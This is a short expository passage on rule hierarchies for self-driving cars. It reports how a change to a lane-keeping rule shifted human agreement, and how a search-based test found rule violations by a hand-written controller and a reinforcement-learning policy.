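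How a rule measures violations can matter as much as its rank. The team changed the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it checked only the car's centre instead of its whole body. This reversed or otherwise changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 78.9%.

The test left out progress, so it doesn't show whether people accept ranking safety strictly above progress, which is the trade-off in the objection about small risks.

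Chang and colleagues also used their rules to look for failures in two simulated drivers, a hand-written controller and a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A search program varied speeds, distances and other details to provoke violations. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned policy broke at least one rule in 97% of runs, compared with 77% for the controller. In scenarios based on accident reports, also without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke a rule in nearly every run, but the controller's violations were more serious. Its average severity score, which gives higher-ranked rules more weight, was 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for the learned policy.
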